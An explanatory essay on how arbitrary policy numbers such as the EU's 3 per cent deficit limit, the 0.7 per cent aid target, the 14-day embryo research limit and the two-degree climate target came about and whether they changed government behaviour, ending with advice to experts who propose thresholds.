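The best-known number in European budget policy came from an office in the French Finance Ministry in 1981, according to *Economy Finance Breakfast with Guy Abeille*, an event notice from ENSAE, where Abeille trained as an economist. CounterPunch's *How Europe’s Budget Straightjacket was Born* (2014) relays his account to a French newspaper. He said officials came up with the figure in less than an hour, "without any theoretical reflection", to give the president an easy rule to use against ministers who wanted more money.

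The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 then set reference values of 3 per cent of GDP for a government's annual deficit and 60 per cent for its debt. Priewe (2020), in *Why 60 and 3 percent?*, concluded that both entered the treaty more or less by coincidence. Buti and Gaspar (2021), in *Maastricht values*, agree that neither has a solid basis in theory or evidence, though they recall that 60 per cent was close to the average debt of the 12 countries negotiating the treaty. The two numbers do fit together if the economy grows by 5 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation:

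0.05 × 60 = 3

If its economy grew by 5 per cent a year in nominal terms, a government with debts of 60 per cent of GDP could run a 3 per cent deficit every year without its debt ratio rising (0.05 × 60 = 3). By 2021 growth was closer to 3 per cent and the same countries' debts were about 100 per cent of GDP, so a 3 per cent deficit would still have kept the ratio stable (0.03 × 100 = 3). Any steady deficit stabilises debt at some level if the economy keeps growing, so this arithmetic gives no reason to choose 3 per cent over another figure.

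According to CVCE, a research centre on European integration, the German finance minister, Theo Waigel, proposed a stricter deficit ceiling of 1 per cent in the 1990s, encouraged by his country's central bank. Other governments badly wanted Germany in the common currency, yet the 1997 pact kept 3 per cent and added a commitment to budgets close to balance or in surplus. This fits the strong claim, because the established number was kept even though a powerful government had proposed another.

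Governments often broke the rule. In 2008 only 11 of the Union's 27 members met both the deficit and debt criteria, according to *Bunching at 3 Percent* (Caselli and Wingender, 2018). But a ceiling can reduce borrowing even in countries that exceed it. Caselli and Wingender tested this with budget records from 1970 to 2017 for countries that were in the Union or might join it. They compared years when the ceiling applied to a country with years when it did not, giving more weight to those years without a ceiling that most resembled the years with one in debt, growth, inflation and other respects.

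They found that about a fifth of the budgets had moved into a band around the ceiling, more than 80 per cent of them from larger deficits. They also estimated that the rule improved budget balances by an average of 1.5 per cent of GDP. Before any adjustment, the average deficit was 2.7 per cent with the rule and 3 per cent without it, so most of the estimated effect depends on how well the weighting made the two groups comparable. The clustering is stronger evidence that the number mattered. If the ceiling had been 4 per cent, budgets would presumably have gathered around 4, so in this case the particular number seems to have changed what governments did. Governments also had an incentive to comply, because a country had to satisfy the deficit rule to join the euro.

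The EU's 3 per cent deficit limit seems to have less influence on national budgets now. Kommersant's *Еврокомиссар заявил о «критическом рубеже» для госфинансов ЕС* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the European Commission forecast a combined deficit of 3.8 per cent for the Union in 2028. The Brussels Times' *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring* (2026) reported that Belgium and France were both heading for 5.7 per cent, and that the Union has never fined a member for its deficit or suspended its funds.

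Even so, the Commission judged that Belgium was following the budget rules and that France's draft budget for 2027 complied with them (The Brussels Times, *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages*, 2026). The treaty's 3 per cent limit remains, but officials now look mainly at how fast a government's spending grows, and they make allowances for defence. Heimberger (2026), in *Europe’s Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*, counts 18 countries that have activated a clause letting them exceed their spending paths by up to 1.5 per cent of GDP a year until 2028.

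### The 0.7 per cent aid target

In 1958 the World Council of Churches suggested that rich countries send at least 1 per cent of their national income to poor ones, counting private loans and investment as well as aid. In *Ghost of 0.7%*, Clemens and Moss (2005) found no record of how the Council chose the figure and think it was just a round number about twice the existing flow. Economists then estimated that poor countries needed roughly $10 billion a year in foreign capital, which happened to be about 1 per cent of rich countries' income.

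Governments cannot control private investment, as the OECD points out in its history of the target, so officials wanted a separate figure for aid. Aid made up about three-quarters of the total, which implied a target of 0.75 per cent. In 1969 the staff of an international commission under Lester Pearson, a former Canadian prime minister, debated whether to use 0.75 or 0.70 per cent. They chose 0.70 as "simple, attainable and adequate", and the United Nations endorsed it the following year.

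Clemens and Moss repeated the economists' calculation with newer data. The method assumes that producing $1 of output a year requires about $3.50 of capital. To grow by 6 per cent, a country therefore has to invest 3.5 × 6 = 21 per cent of its output, and foreigners have to supply whatever its own people do not save.

| The 58 poorest countries | 1963 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment needed, as a share of their output | 21% | 21% |
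| Their own savings, as a share of their output | 13.1% | 20.3% |
| Gap for foreigners to fill | $7.8 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Gap as a share of rich countries' output | 0.64% | 0.03% |
| Part of that share to come from aid | 0.48% | 0.01% |

Developing countries as a whole saved 28 per cent of their output in 2003, more than the 21 per cent required, so for them the method gives a negative amount of aid. Clemens and Moss use the 0.01 per cent result to show that the method was never a sensible way to decide how much aid to give, not to recommend that figure.

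Before 2005 no government had promised in a United Nations forum to reach the 0.7 per cent aid target. Most had agreed only to make efforts towards it, and the United States avoided committing to the figure even as a goal. The target still became more famous. Clemens and Moss counted 45 mentions in leading English-language newspapers from 1980 to 1984 and 584 from 2000 to 2004, though fuller archives for the later years may explain some of the rise. Aid fell from 0.54 per cent of donors' income in 1961 to about 0.25 per cent in 2003.

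A few countries did reach the target. Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had passed it by 2005, but they may have been generous for other reasons. Britain offers clearer evidence that the target itself affected spending. It reached 0.7 per cent in 2013, made the target law in 2015, and spent almost exactly that share every year through 2020. Officials must have been managing the aid budget to match the target, because the share would not have stayed so steady for eight years by chance. The government then cut aid to 0.5 per cent in 2021 and later announced a further cut to 0.3 per cent by 2027, despite the law.

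### The 14-day limit on embryo research

After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation in 1978, the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules. In its 1984 report, the committee proposed that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about day 15, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears and marks where the body will form. After that, an embryo can no longer split into twins.

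The committee could therefore cite a biological event for its limit, but so could people who preferred other limits. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form. Others wanted the limit set at the point when the embryo would normally have finished implanting in the womb. Warnock later defended a fixed number of days by saying that anyone can count to 14.

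An American ethics board recommended a 14-day limit on embryo research in 1979, before Mary Warnock proposed it in Britain, but the federal government never acted on the recommendation. The British Parliament made it a crime in 1990 to keep an embryo beyond 14 days, and several other countries adopted the rule.

For three decades scientists found the 14-day limit on human embryo research easy to obey, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for much more than a week. In 2016 a British team and an American team reached 12 or 13 days and stopped their experiments because of the limit, although no federal law required the Americans to do so. Both teams might otherwise have continued, so this is good evidence that the limit influenced what scientists did.

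Pressure to change the rule also grew once it began to restrict research. In 2021 the main international society for stem cell research removed longer experiments from its list of prohibited work. In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator proposed extending the limit to 28 days, but neither step changed British law.

### What the survivors had in common

| Number | Backing in government | Cost at first | What became of it |
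|---|---|---|---|
| 20% emissions cut by 2005 | A few governments | High, because emissions were rising | Missed and dropped |
| 350 ppm | Some vulnerable countries | Very high, because the air was already above it | In no climate treaty |
| 10^20 operations a second | White House until 2025 | Low, a reporting duty | Dropped from California's second bill |
| 3% deficit | French officials, then the European Union | Moderate, with euro membership as a reward | In a treaty, often exceeded |
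| 0.7% aid | United Nations bodies, some European governments | Low, because it was voluntary | Famous, mostly missed |
| 14 days | British Parliament | None until about 2016 | In law and obeyed |
| Two degrees | European Union | Low, because the deadline was distant | In a treaty, not on course |
| 10^26 operations | White House, then several states | Low, because no known model had reached it | In state law |

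Simplicity doesn't explain why some numbers lasted and others failed, because every number in the table is simple. It may still be necessary, since a complicated number might never get far enough to be included.

Government backing matters more. The 14-day limit failed in Washington but succeeded in London within about a decade, based on much the same biology, because British ministers eventually introduced a bill. Backing still doesn't guarantee success, as Waigel's 1 per cent shows.

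How little a target required of governments at first best explains the climate cases. The Toronto target required them to reverse the growth of emissions within 17 years, and the 350 ppm target required them to undo growth that had already happened. The two-degree limit let them postpone the hard decisions. Cointe and colleagues observe that most of the negotiators and governments who make promises for 2050 will be gone by then. The same explanation doesn't fit the AI cluster threshold, which also required little at first but disappeared.

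Luck must explain some of the rest. California legislators introduced a bill with the 10^26 threshold less than a year before President Trump revoked the executive order it came from. If he had returned to office a year earlier, they might have had no federal number to copy. Eight cases are too few to show how much each explanation contributes, especially because ministers readily support a number that requires little of them, which makes the effects of low demands and strong backing hard to separate.

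### Would a different climate number have produced the same policy?

The two-degree target clearly influenced the language of climate policy. In *Governing by targets*, Morseletto, Biermann and Pattberg (2017) argue that the target prescribed policy in its early, mainly European phase but became largely symbolic once the United Nations endorsed it, because no shared programme of binding emissions cuts came with it.

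Governments often based their emission cuts on something other than the two-degree target. Oppenheimer and Petsonk judge that the Kyoto limits depended mainly on feasibility, although European researchers had tried to work out which emissions would keep the two-degree option open. In 2007, Europe promised unconditionally to cut emissions by 20 per cent. That same year, the IPCC associated cuts of 25 to 40 per cent by industrialised countries with a good chance of staying near two degrees. European leaders would have promised more if they had derived their promise from the temperature limit.

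Britain provides something closer to an experiment, because it changed its long-term emissions goal as the climate limit behind it changed.

| Year | Climate limit advisers worked from | Cut by 2050, from 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 550 ppm of carbon dioxide | About 60% |
| 2008 | Warming close to two degrees | 80% |
| 2019 | The Paris aims, including 1.5 degrees | 100%, after subtracting removals |

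A stricter limit led to a stricter law each time, which suggests that a different number would have produced a different long-term goal. But wind and solar power also became much cheaper, and by 2019 there were large climate protests in London. Parliament left its existing emission budgets, which ran to 2032, unchanged, so the new number immediately changed the goal for 2050 but had much less effect on the decade ahead.

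British emissions have roughly halved since 1990, in large part because power companies replaced coal with gas and then with wind. The switch to gas began in the early 1990s, before European ministers adopted the two-degree limit, and happened mostly because gas was cheap. Elsewhere, German subsidies and Chinese factories did much to lower the price of solar panels. Those policies were partly motivated by concern about the climate, but they would probably have been the same if the limit had been 2.5 degrees.

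The clearest example of the two-degree target changing what a government did is a Dutch court case. In 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an order requiring the government to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The judges relied on the IPCC's range of cuts for staying within two degrees, and 25 per cent was the bottom of that range. The government closed a coal-fired power station in Amsterdam several years early, partly to comply. A higher temperature limit would have implied smaller cuts, and the power station might have kept running.

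Suppose the German council had added a full degree to the warmest known temperature, and Europe had adopted 2.5 degrees. With 0.45 °C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, the extra half degree would allow

0.5 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 = 1,111 billion tonnes

or about 25 years of current emissions. That would be an enormous difference if governments emitted exactly what their limit allowed. In fact, their present policies would miss either limit.

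Governments' current promises would look adequate under a 2.5-degree limit, and island states, campaigners and judges would lose much of their case for demanding more. With that limit, emissions so far would probably have been similar, mid-century promises weaker and successful lawsuits fewer. The strong claim is therefore mostly right about what governments say but only partly right about what they have done. The number may have more effect on what they do in future if the laws made to match it survive.

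### Deciding whether to propose one

An expert proposing a number should choose it as if it will last for 40 years, even though it will probably be forgotten. Abeille had no reason to think that the number he worked out in an hour for a French president would end up in a European treaty.

Experts who give no figure because they think the evidence is too thin may leave the choice to people who know less or have more at stake. After the 1992 climate convention left "dangerous" undefined, for example, Europe chose its own number. Experts can instead offer a range, say which part is judgement, and show what other values would imply.

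Experts who set a threshold should also publish the calculation behind it. Clemens and Moss could show that the reasoning for the aid target no longer held because the economists of the 1960s had written down their assumptions. Nobody can update the 3 percent deficit limit in the same way, because Abeille came up with it in under an hour and left no such calculation to rerun with newer data.

To change conduct, a number needs to be one that a particular person or government can meet or miss. Finance ministers answer for their own deficits every year, and British officials could steer the aid budget to 0.7 per cent. No single government can hold warming to two degrees, so a proposal for a shared limit needs to specify who must do what, even though Toronto's experience suggests that such detail makes a proposal harder to adopt.

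A proposer can reduce opposition to a limit by setting it beyond what anyone can yet do, as Warnock's committee did for embryo research. But people may abandon the limit once they are able to reach it. Embryo researchers did not do so in 2016, but by then the limit had been criminal law in Britain for 26 years and a professional norm well beyond Britain.
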